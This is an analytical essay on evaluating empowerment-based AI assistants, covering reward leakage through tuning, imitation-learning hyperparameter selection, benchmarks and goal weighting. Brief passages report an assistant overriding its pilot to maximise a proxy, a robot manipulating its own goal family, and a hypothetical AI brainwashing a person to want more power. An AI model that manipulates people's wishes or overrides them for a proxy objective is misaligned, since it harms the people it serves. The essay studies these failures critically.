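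Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, counting one more person always lowers the group's calculated power, however well off that person is, because each person adds something to the sum. An evaluator can therefore compare two assistants only by counting the same people for both. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts to arise in large populations, as they do in welfare economics. Their 2025 experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test how the rule divides power between people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove their results about empowerment and attainable goals for only one human, and describe this as the base case for an extension to several.

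## Where task rewards enter training and tuning

An evaluator computes the final score after the assistant has been trained and tuned, but task success may already have shaped the assistant through its training reward or the choice of its settings.

The table shows what Du and colleagues, Myers and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues report about how they built their assistants.

| Assistant | Task reward in training | What the human was doing in training | How the developers chose the settings |
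|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld assistant (2020) | None | Heading for the goal, but the assistant used only the human's position | No tuning reported |
| Lunar Lander copilot (2020) | For landing between the flags | Mostly trying to land between the flags | By performance with simulated pilots |
| Kitchen assistant (2024) | None | Imitating people who were cooking | Not stated |
| Coding assistant (2025) | None | Attempting programming problems | Not stated for the simulation; by participants' preferences for the user study |

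### Learning from landings

The reward in Du and colleagues' general method includes only the empowerment bonus and requirements unrelated to the person's particular goal. The gridworld assistant fits this description because its count of possible arrangements did not depend on whether the human reached the goal. Someone still had to choose how many steps ahead the assistant looked.

In Lunar Lander, the supposedly general part of the reward contained the goal, because it depended on landing between the flags. The copilot couldn't see the flags, but it had the pilot's last 20 commands. If the flags are on the left and the pilot keeps pressing left, a copilot that follows those commands will land between the flags more often. Rewarding those landings therefore strengthens its tendency to fly left when the pilot presses left. With enough training, it could act much as if it had inferred the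 goal, without having a list of goals.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that a copilot trained on landings implicitly tries to infer the goal from the pilot's commands, though they consider this very hard. Their copilots' weak response to the sensor-only pilot's steering suggests that they had little success in inferring it. One reviewer of the paper thought the design looked like a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance and asked why, if it wasn't, the reward included landing at all.

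The same reviewer noticed a likely reason, which is that landing lowers the empowerment proxy. The proxy measures how widely random commands would scatter the craft, and a craft about to touch down has few places left to go. Entering the corridor lowered the leader's choice in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid in the same way. Du and colleagues found that when the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. The landing reward was there to make the copilot let the pilot land.

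The weight on empowerment determines how the copilot trades stability against landing, and the definition of empowerment doesn't specify that weight. Hovering scores very well if empowerment is the only measure. Du and colleagues could tell that 0.001 was a good weight only from task performance, so task success shaped the copilot through the choice of weight as well as through the training reward.

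Trying many weights can also inflate a result by luck. A range from 0.00001 to 10 contains seven powers of ten. If seven weights all gave a true landing rate of 10%, the best would appear to give about 14% if a developer tested each over 100 games, and about 11% over 1,000 games. Du and colleagues' landing rates come from about 1,000 games each, so such luck is very unlikely to explain the noisy pilot's large gain from the bonus. The search over weights mainly provided information about how much stability is useful for landing.

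Du and colleagues also used landing rates to select their results, reporting only the best copilot of each kind for each simulated pilot. This treats the two kinds equally, but the figures show how a pilot would perform if someone had already measured its landing rate with every copilot. Nobody will have made those measurements for a new user.

In the user study, the researchers fixed the weight before the participants played, so a search over weights couldn't have inflated the participants' gain from the bonus. However, both copilots kept learning from landings during play, which is easy in a game because the program has the flags' positions. A robot in someone's kitchen could learn this way only if somebody told it after each attempt whether the person had got what they wanted.

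### Learning from a partner who has a goal

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* received no credit for finished dishes. Its training repeated three steps:

1. The assistant and the simulated human act together, and the program records what happens.
2. Neural networks learn to predict later states, both with and without knowing the human's action.
3. The assistant is rewarded according to how much knowing the action improved the prediction.

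For example, suppose a pot is full a little later. If the probability of this was 0.2 without knowing the human's action and 0.8 when the action is known, the assistant's reward is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. The reward is the same whether or not anyone wanted a full pot.

But the later states in this calculation are ones the pair actually reached, and those depend on what the human is trying to do. Myers and colleagues didn't write a reward for soup, but they did supply a partner who makes it. That partner carries onions to pots, so its actions mostly affect onions and pots. If the recorded players had spent their time arranging plates on the floor, the same training would presumably have produced an assistant that helps arrange plates.

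They consider this an advantage because it directs help towards the states the person wants to reach. Their proof that empowerment is linked to reward also depends on it. They first show that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment is no greater than the information the human's actions carry about their reward function, and then that this information is limited by how much reward the human gets. Someone who acts at random reveals nothing about what they want, so we could conclude nothing useful from the proof about an assistant for that person.

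A partner's behaviour still provides much less information than a task reward, because it shows what people do when they pursue a goal, including what they do badly, but not how well things turned out. If the cook has a bad habit, such as starting a new pot when another is nearly full, an assistant rewarded for finished dishes would learn to work around it, since that produces more dishes. An assistant trained on effective empowerment is not rewarded for extra dishes and may learn to support the habit.

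Task performance probably affected the design. The paper leaves the exact settings to its public code and doesn't explain how the researchers chose them, but it does compare several versions of the method. Giving the prediction networks the assistant's own action as an input helped, especially in gridworlds with many blocks. A mathematically simpler version of the objective was less effective in practice. Comparisons like these need a measure of effectiveness, which in the main experiments was the human's reward.

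### Learning from attempted programs

Ellis and colleagues trained on data that contained no rewards, ratings or records of accepted suggestions. They kept solutions that failed the test cases, so incorrect programs counted the same as correct ones in training. This is the strongest evidence in any of these papers that task success didn't enter through the training data.

The data did contain purposes, since every program was an attempt to solve a problem. Ellis and colleagues also assume that people would accept a suggestion identical to what they went on to write, so no one needs to accept or reject suggestions during training. This assumption is reasonable for a closing bracket or a standard loop, but less so for a clumsy first draft, where the programmer might have preferred something better.

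Two other influences came from outside the training data. The assistant is instructed to try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be, although the training method doesn't estimate the programmer's goal. The assistant in the user study also started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so people's views about what makes a good response had probably shaped it before Ellis and colleagues began.

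The most important setting was the probability threshold that decides where a suggestion ends. It was about 80% (0.32 bits) in the simulation and about 6% (4 bits) in the user study. If every token had a probability of 95%, the simulation's threshold would allow four tokens and the user study's would allow 54. Token probabilities vary more in real code, but the two thresholds still produce very different assistants.

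The researchers don't explain how they chose 0.32, but they based 4 on the pilot participants' preferences. The abstract describes a method that needs no additional human feedback. That is true of the training data but not of the version people tested, because human approval determined how much that version would write before handing control back. How much to write is almost the entire question for an assistant meant to leave important decisions to the programmer.

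The pilot doesn't make the main study's comparison unfair, because Ellis and colleagues also used it to choose the other assistant, so people compared a well-liked version of each. The result shows that people enjoy an empowerment assistant whose threshold suits them, but it doesn't show how a developer could have found that threshold without asking anyone.

### The same problem in imitation learning

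Imitation learning trains an agent to copy demonstrations, usually because nobody can write down a good reward function for the task. Researchers tend to test it on tasks that do have a reward function, and they commonly use that reward to choose the algorithm's settings. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, object that developers who had the reward could train the agent on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

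To see how much this matters, they tested three imitation algorithms on nine simulated tasks, five with robots that walk or run and four with a robot hand. For each pairing of algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, using 100 combinations of settings with five random seeds each. They then simulated a developer who tries 25 of the 100 combinations and keeps the agent that looks best by some criterion. They measured how much reward the chosen agent earned, and repeated this process 100 times for each criterion.

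When the selection criterion was the reward, all three algorithms could match or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. On one of the hand tasks, an agent that copied the demonstrator's actions did significantly better than the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues say this shouldn't happen and blame the selection. When the criterion didn't use the reward, all three algorithms did much worse on the hand tasks. Published results that rely on the reward for tuning can therefore greatly overstate what a developer without the reward would achieve.

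Du and colleagues' results are similarly limited, because they show only what an empowerment bonus can do once someone has found a good weight for it. The designer of a wheelchair that helps people get wherever they want to go would have to choose some destinations and count arrivals to find the weight in the same way.

### Tests in which the world gives the goal away

An environment can reveal the goal even when developers have no access to the reward. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In many Atari games, a player who doesn't do the right thing gets stuck or dies, so agents that act purely out of curiosity tend to score well. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, other researchers set an imitation method's learned reward to a constant, which removed everything it had learned about the demonstrations.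 The method still reached about a third of expert performance, because the robot collected more reward the longer it stayed upright, and staying upright is most of the task.

Lunar Lander could have a similar bias, since keeping the craft steady helps wherever the flags are. A useful control would keep the copilot's landing reward but replace the empowerment bonus with a bonus for keeping the craft level. If this copilot did as well as the empowerment copilot, the benefit would come from stability, and the experiment would give little reason to expect empowerment to help in a task where stability matters less.

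Shah and colleagues responded with BASALT, a competition set in the game Minecraft, where players pursue many different goals. Each of its four tasks has a written description but no reward function. One task is to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Human raters watch videos of two agents and decide which did better. A developer can still watch videos and make changes, but can't automatically test hundreds of settings and keep the one with the highest score. According to *BEDD* (2023), which released a large dataset from the competition, in most benchmarks for learning from human feedback, that feedback still isn't essential for working out what the task is.

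Rules against using hidden information are also hard to enforce. In a discussion of *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the benchmark's creators said that the organisers inspect competitors' training code. But a competitor could tune an agent using internal details of the simulator and put only the resulting numbers in the code. The creator thought that doing this would be difficult and hardly worth the effort, and said that outside the competition the benchmark relies on researchers to follow the rules. Even when researchers are honest, someone reading the code can't tell whether a weight of 0.001 came from a guess or from a thousand games.

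### Tuning on other goals and partners

Developers can tune an assistant on one set of goals and test it on another. Hussenot and colleagues tested this approach by choosing settings on some tasks and using them on a different one. The approach worked better when they tuned on more tasks, but even when they tuned on all the other tasks of the same type, it did worse than the best criterion that used no reward.

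Some settings failed badly when transferred to another task. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the demonstrator's performance, one algorithm scored 1.19 on the hopping robot with settings chosen for that robot, but only 0.12 on a four-legged robot with the same settings. Settings chosen for the four-legged robot scored 1.03 on that robot and 1.09 on the hopping robot. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that settings transfer better to easy tasks than to hard ones, so tuning on tasks at least as hard as the test tasks is probably best.

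In ability-based assistance, the kind of goal matters as well as its difficulty. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, most of the horizons that opened the door failed in the corridor, so a developer who tuned on the door alone could easily have picked a bad one. The tuning goals should therefore include some that reduce a person's options.

The partners should differ too. Du and colleagues chose the weight with simulated pilots, and the copilot with that weight still helped people, which is some evidence that a weight can carry over to new partners. But the goal was the same in both cases. A reviewer also pointed out that an overly aggressive copilot might change how people behave, and simulated pilots that never adapt can't reveal this. If Du and colleagues had published results for every pairing of copilot and simulated pilot, not just the best for each pilot, readers could have seen how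 well a copilot does with a kind of pilot it didn't train with.

### Fixing the settings in advance

A developer can also choose the settings before seeing any results and keep them fixed. This rules out tuning on the test, but the method may perform worse if it is sensitive to its settings.

Some methods aren't very sensitive to their settings. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses the value 1.25 for one setting throughout and reports that performance is generally robust to changes in it, though a value of 2 did much worse on a maze task. The paper established this robustness by plotting rewards, so a developer without access to rewards could not have checked it this way. Hussenot and colleagues found the three algorithms they tested quite sensitive, and concluded that imitation methods may need separate tuning for each task.

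Guessing Du and colleagues' weight would be risky. The values they tried differ by a factor of up to a million, and the largest could well produce a copilot that won't land. Setting the coding assistant's threshold would be safer because its effect is easier to foresee. A developer can read a few hundred suggestions at each threshold and see where the suggestions tend to stop. But choosing the right stopping point again requires a judgement about what programmers want.

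### Selecting without a reward

The most encouraging result in Hussenot and colleagues' study came from a criterion that doesn't use a reward. It ranks agents by how closely the situations they get into resemble those in the demonstrations. When the simulated developer used it to choose both the algorithm and the settings, the chosen agents performed about as well as the demonstrator in the walking and hand tasks.

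Ability-based assistants have no obvious equivalent of this criterion, which works because the demonstrations show someone doing the task well. These assistants are for people whose goals are unknown and who may be struggling. If a developer recorded skilled pilots and chose the copilot that made other people's flights most like theirs, the recordings would reintroduce information about the goal, because skilled pilots fly to the flags.

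Choosing the settings by estimated empowerment instead would work badly for the weight on an empowerment bonus. A higher weight generally makes the copilot pursue the proxy more strongly, so the developer would end up choosing a copilot that hovers. Hussenot and colleagues' results are also evidence against using a method's own objective as the criterion. Two of their algorithms learn or construct a reward from the demonstrations, and choosing settings by that reward worked poorly. A criterion can also favour whichever method trains on it. Selecting agents by how closely they copied individual actions tended to pick the algorithm that trains on that measure, even where another algorithm performed better. Selecting assistants by empowerment would probably favour the ones trained to maximise it, whether or not they help more.

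Any such criterion is also limited by what observations can reveal about the reward. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver whose performance depends on distance in a way that the learner doesn't know. No number of observations of the driving is then enough to work out a driving policy's expected reward. Suppose one driving assistant stays 10 metres behind the car in front and another stays 40 metres behind. The first may be better for a passenger in a hurry and the second for a nervous one, but the recorded distances are the same for both passengers. To choose between the assistants, a developer has to add an assumption, such as that the recorded drivers already drive the way passengers want. Hussenot and colleagues' criterion makes an assumption of this kind about its demonstrators.

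Asking people, as Ellis and colleagues did, is a sensible alternative when nobody can define success. But it lets human approval influence the tuning, and Hussenot and colleagues warn that selecting by biased human judgements can produce biased agents. People who try an assistant for 15 minutes may prefer a threshold they would find annoying after a month.

Whichever method developers use to choose a setting, they can make the choice matter less by reporting results for every setting they tried. If Ellis and colleagues' assistant beat the alternatives at every threshold from 0.32 to 4, readers would hardly need to know how the researchers picked one. But if it won only near 4, much of its advantage would be due to the pilot participants' preferences.

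## Whether choosing the test goals amounts to specifying a reward

Ability-based assistance is meant to spare developers from deciding what people want, but nearly every test of it has begun with somebody deciding what counts as success. One can argue in four steps that this defeats the purpose:

1. To judge whether an assistant helps, an evaluator has to say which outcomes count as good for the person.
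2. A set of such outcomes, with a weight for each, is a probability distribution over reward functions.
3. Developers keep the methods that score well on this set and drop the others.
4. The reward specification has therefore moved from the assistant to its evaluator.

If this is right, ability-based assistance still depends on a guess about what people want. The guess is harder to notice because it is built into the test rather than the assistant.

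### Judging help without naming outcomes

An evaluator has to name outcomes to show that people get what they pursue. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that a score can't guarantee that people get what they pursue if swapping the outcomes of different goals leaves the score unchanged, as it does with empowerment. For example, the evaluator has to check whether a person who wanted tea got it, which makes tea one of the outcomes that count.

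An evaluator doesn't need a list of goals to compare two assistants if a person who always chooses well can get everything with the first that they can get with the second, just as quickly and reliably, and something else besides. The first assistant is then at least as good for them whatever they want, though it may not be better, since they may have no use for the extra option. But few assistants only add options. Leaving a door open, for example, lets a person walk through but also lets in a draught. Extra options can also lead to worse choices, as when a long menu makes people more likely to pick the wrong item.

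A more ambitious defence is that nearly everybody wants to be able to do more, so an evaluator can measure ability without asking what it is for. Cannell (2022), in the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that knowledge, health, wealth and influence are useful for almost any final goal, so the best plans for different goals become more alike as people plan further ahead. On this view, empowerment is close to the median of everything an agent might want, and a safe AI needs to empower people but doesn't need a detailed model of their values. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* cites work by Turner and colleagues as similarly suggesting that most reward functions favour having more choices in future.

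Cannell accepts that some values deviate from empowerment, but considers them the least stable ones and thinks that building them into an AI could be disastrous. One commenter replied that these values determine what kind of future people get. The commenter also shared a worry that an AI trying to empower someone would have them accumulate resources and never spend them. To address this, Cannell suggested either matching the AI's discount rate to the person's or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

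Both remedies require information about what people want. A supporter of the approach conceded something similar in a comment on another forum post, *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment* (2022). The supporter described empowerment as a simpler stand-in for the long-term part of what humanity wants, but added that some explicit modelling seemed hard to avoid.

This concession matters a lot for evaluation because the tests, such as a game of Lunar Lander or a 15-minute coding session, are much shorter than the horizon Cannell's argument needs. Du and colleagues' copilot hovered when empowerment had too much weight. If fuel had been limited and years of work had been waiting on the ground, landing might well have been the empowering choice. But an evaluator who can't run a test for years has to specify landing as the goal.

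The claim that most reward functions favour having choices also depends on how reward functions are counted. Deciding how common each one is amounts to the same decision as weighting the goals in a test.

### The theorem that links empowerment to reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues prove a claim of this kind and state their way of counting openly. For a long enough horizon, they show that

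√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time. J is their reward on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and e is about 2.72.

Rearranging the inequality shows that average reward is at least (e/β) · √E. The proof measures information in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If a person has 1 bit of effective empowerment, their average reward is at least 0.45 when β is 5 and at least 0.11 when β is 20. The guarantee is weaker for a more reliable person (higher β) because someone who reacts to tiny differences in reward can reveal a lot through their actions even when little is at stake.

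The guaranteed minimum is only a lower limit on the person's average reward, so an assistant could raise that minimum from 0.2 to 0.3 while the actual average fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

The proof uses a horizon so long that no single action affects where the person ends up, which also changes what effective empowerment measures. An action still carries information about the distant future, but only because both depend on what the person wants. For example, someone who heads for the kitchen this morning will probably spend much of next year in kitchens, but this morning's walk won't be the cause. The theorem therefore links reward to how much people's actions reveal about what they want, rather than to influence in the ordinary sense of changing what happens.

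The proof relies heavily on two assumptions. One is that the person can eventually reach every state of the world. As used in the proof, this means that nothing they do has permanent effects, which rules out many of the decisions people care about most.

The other assumption is that people's reward functions are distributed as if a fixed total of value were divided at random among all the states, with every possible division equally likely. (Myers and colleagues then shift the rewards so that they average zero.) In a world with 1,000 states, ten of which include dinner, those ten receive 1% of the total on average. They would still receive 1% if the other 990 states differed from one another only in the position of a chair.

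An average over such reward functions can hide a serious failure. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that wants a child. Suppose the couple could choose among eight holiday destinations each year without a child, and two with one. The choice of holiday would then give them 3 bits of empowerment a year without a child and 1 bit with one. Over ten years, ignoring any discount, an assistant that maximised total empowerment would gain 20 bits by keeping them childless. Very few of the reward functions in the uniform distribution give a child as much weight as this couple does, so their loss would hardly lower the average.

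Myers and colleagues say that their argument also works for some other distributions, but in general needs a correction term that favours states people are more likely to value. That seems right, and the correction would help the couple. But to write it, a developer has to know which states people are more likely to value. The theorem therefore avoids the need for a reward specification only if all states are equally likely to matter to people, which hardly anyone believes.

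### A set of goals is less than a reward

A set of weighted goals translates easily into a distribution over reward functions. The goal of having tea becomes a reward function that equals 1 if the person gets tea and 0 otherwise, and the goal's weight becomes the probability of that reward function. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham define a separate reward for each possible goal in much this way.

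Even individual power, which has no explicit weights, fits this description. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it can be read as a measure of the probability of success when all goals are equally likely. The robot that computes it has no belief about the person's goal, but the formula gives the same answer as if the robot believed all goals were equally likely.

A distribution over reward functions specifies much less than a single reward function does. Suppose half of a group want tea and the other half want a walk. An evaluator could average their wishes into a single reward function that gives 0.5 for tea and 0.5 for a walk. An assistant that makes everyone tea would then score 0.5, and so would one that lets each person choose, so the assistant would get no credit for responding to the person. If the evaluator instead scores the assistant on each person's own goal and then averages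 the scores, making everyone tea still scores 0.5, but letting each person choose scores 1.

Specifying a set of goals also requires less knowledge than specifying one person's reward. An evaluator can list common household goals without knowing which of them matter to a particular person, or how that person would trade one off against another. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. They expect this to remove the need for data about particular individuals and to reduce the risk from wrong models of what those individuals want.

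This is a good reply to the claim that evaluators have specified a person's reward. But developers of goal inference don't specify one either. In an assistance game, the designer supplies only a distribution over possible rewards, and evaluators of ability-based assistance supply the same kind of object when they choose test goals. So it isn't obvious that they need to specify less than goal inference requires, even though they are trying to replace it.

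Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to combine the two approaches that shows how close they are. If the robot weighted each goal in individual power by its current probability, and updated the probabilities as it watched the person, it would move towards an assistance game. Its learning rate would determine how much it behaved like each kind of assistant, with a rate of zero leaving the weights permanently equal.

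Ellis and colleagues use similar weights without stating them. They say their method makes no assumptions about the programmer's goal and that it favours actions that are "helpful for the most people". Which actions those are depends on who the people are and what they are doing. The method gets this information from a language model's estimates of likely code, so someone writing an ordinary loop gets more help than someone with an unusual plan.

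The two approaches differ most in what happens when the list of goals is wrong. If a developer of goal inference forgets that people might want to go out on the balcony, the assistant may infer that a person walking there is heading for the desk, and push a box into their way. If an evaluator of ability-based assistance forgets the same goal, the assistant may well clear the way to the balcony anyway, and the mistake affects only the score. This is a considerable advantage of ability-based assistance for someone who has to live with the assistant.

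### How much a score can shape an assistant

The advantage shrinks if developers use the scores to decide what to build. Measuring how often people get tea doesn't make tea the assistant's objective. But Du and colleagues chose the weight on empowerment that gave the best landing performance, which made the measurement part of the design.

Picking one of k versions of an assistant conveys at most log₂ k bits of information. Choosing among seven weights for Du and colleagues' copilot would therefore convey at most 2.8 bits about what pilots wanted. By comparison, a training signal that records only whether the craft landed can convey up to 500 bits over 500 games. Picking out one house plan from the 10^400 in Laidlaw and colleagues' building game takes more than 1,300 bits, so choosing among seven versions of an assistant could not specify a particular person's dream house.

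This supports the view that selection is a much weaker influence than training. Selection can still do harm, though, because a few bits can settle the most important question. For example, choosing between a copilot that lands and one that hovers takes only one bit.

The choice of test goals also affects later research. A developer who read how badly Du and colleagues' method did in the harder gridworld would sensibly drop it, though every goal in that test was a square that a simulated human wanted to walk to. If later researchers keep using the same gridworld, the goals chosen in 2020 will continue to influence which methods they pursue, including methods for people who want something quite different.

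Developers may also be tempted to choose goals on which their assistant does well. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals could lead to wishful thinking, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of its own goal family. A company with a product to sell has the same incentive. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the goals before seeing any results.

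### Results that hold for many sets of goals

The choice of goals matters less if the same assistant beats its rival on many different sets of goals. If it does at least as well as its rival on every goal that anyone proposes, changing the weights on the goals can't reverse the ranking, and nobody has to agree on what people want. This is probably the best answer to the objection that evaluators have covertly specified a reward, because a different evaluator would reach the same result.

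The existing results have some of this robustness. Myers and colleagues' assistant won in the harder gridworlds and in three kitchens, and Ellis and colleagues' assistants won with two simulated programmers. But Ellis and colleagues used the same programming problems with both programmers, so they showed that the result holds for different partners but did not test different goals. In the gridworlds and kitchens, being able to move around and reach things is useful for nearly any task, so even fifty more goals of that sort would add little. A goal that requires giving up options, such as walking into the dead-end corridor in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid, would be a much harder test.

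When an assistant doesn't win for all sets of goals, the claim that it wins for most of them depends on how common each set is. The claim about most reward functions has the same problem.

### Splitting one goal into two

In the earlier example, dividing the kitchen and the study into smaller places changed which assistant had the better average success rate. Individual power has the same weakness because of an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality. Under this axiom, the score depends on how many goals the person can attain and how well, not on which goals they are.

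Suppose the list contains only tea and a walk. In one situation, the person can certainly have tea but not a walk. In another, they can go for a walk but not have tea. The person can attain one goal in each situation, so both give 0 bits of individual power. Now suppose the evaluator replaces tea with green tea and black tea, and the person in the first situation can have either.

| Goals on the list | Only tea available | Only a walk available |
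|---|---|---|
| Tea; a walk | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Green tea; black tea; a walk | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Green tea; black tea; walks to the park, the river, the shop and the church | 1 bit | 2 bits |

An assistant that maximises individual power would rather make tea available with the second list and a walk available with the third, even though the kettle and the front door are the same in every row.

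The evaluator could restore the tie by splitting tea's original weight between green and black tea. This works only if someone has decided that the two are versions of one goal. They are for a guest who will drink anything hot, but a guest who can't stand green tea needs black tea to be available as well. The right number of goals therefore depends on which differences people care about, and the evaluator had hoped to avoid specifying those.

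If every state of the world counts as a goal, whoever builds the world model makes this decision. If the model records where people are to the nearest metre, a walk may have a thousand possible end points, or about 10 bits, while tea still has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. Empowerment also depends on the model, because it counts distinguishable states, and so does the uniform distribution in Myers and colleagues' theorem. If a programmer divides one state into two, that part of the world gets a larger share of the total value.

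### Scoring by the worst case

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by scoring an assistant only on the goal it serves worst. In the earlier example with four goals, the first assistant would score 0.7, since it succeeds 70% of the time on every goal, and the second would score 0.2, its success rate on its two weakest goals. Splitting tea into two goals wouldn't change the score if people succeed equally often with both kinds, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the minimum. Worst-case scoring also protects people with unusual wishes, whose goals may have little effect on an average.

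However, the list of goals becomes more important, because adding a single goal can decide the result. Suppose the evaluator adds a fifth goal, such as repairing an antique clock, at which people succeed 10% of the time with the first assistant and 15% with the second. The scores are now 0.1 and 0.15, so the second assistant wins. Adding a goal that nobody can attain, such as reaching the moon within an hour, reduces both scores to zero.

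Using regret avoids some of this trouble. For each goal, the evaluator subtracts the assistant's success rate from the best rate that any available assistant achieves, then reports the largest gap. An impossible goal adds no regret because no assistant does better. With the clock included, the first assistant's largest gap is 0.3, on the two goals that the second always attains, and the second assistant's is 0.5, so the first wins again. But the second would win if the fifth goal were instead one on which people succeeded 10% of the time with the first assistant and 90% with the second.

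The family could in principle include every possible reward function. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a result by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine that covers this case, for agents that learn skills for themselves by maximising mutual information. If such an agent later adapts to a new reward in a particular way, its learned mixture of skills is the starting point that minimises regret when an adversary picks the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that these skills are not optimal for every possible reward.

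A guarantee that holds even when an adversary picks the reward is more attractive than an average over a uniform distribution, but it is less suited to assistants. The adversary can pick a reward that no human has ever had, such as one for having every cup in the house upside down and all the lights flashing. An assistant that does its best for someone with that reward may have to do less for everyone else. Most evaluators would want to exclude such rewards, which requires them to say which rewards are realistic.

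### Letting people choose the goals

If the person being helped says what counts as success, the job of specifying the reward shifts again, from the evaluator to that person. This doesn't refute the argument that judging help requires a specification, but it removes most of the objection to relying on one. For example, few people mind if a test of help with cooking depends on what the cook wants to eat.

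The evaluator still has to combine the answers. Suppose one participant lists ten goals and another lists two, and an assistant attains all ten of the first participant's goals and neither of the second's. Its success rate is 83% if every goal counts equally, but 50% if every person does. When goals count equally, someone who writes "make tea" and "make coffee" has twice as much influence on the result as someone who writes "make a hot drink". Counting people equally seems fairer and removes the incentive to write a longer list, but it doesn't account for how much each goal matters to the participant. Participants could indicate this by dividing 100 points among their goals.

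The evaluator must also decide which of a person's wishes to use if those wishes change. The commenter who questioned Cannell's proposal imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give the person on Tuesday, or brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, so that they gathered more for themselves from then on. The commenter couldn't see how an empowerment formula would treat the two cases properly. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than a human would do better to create the wealth itself. That may be true, but it makes the person's safety depend on which method is more efficient.

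A list of goals written on Sunday, unlike one written on Tuesday, would reveal the difference, because the brainwashed person would no longer be pursuing those goals. But an evaluator who always uses Sunday's list will also mark down an assistant that taught someone about a better option on Monday, even if the person is glad to have changed their mind.
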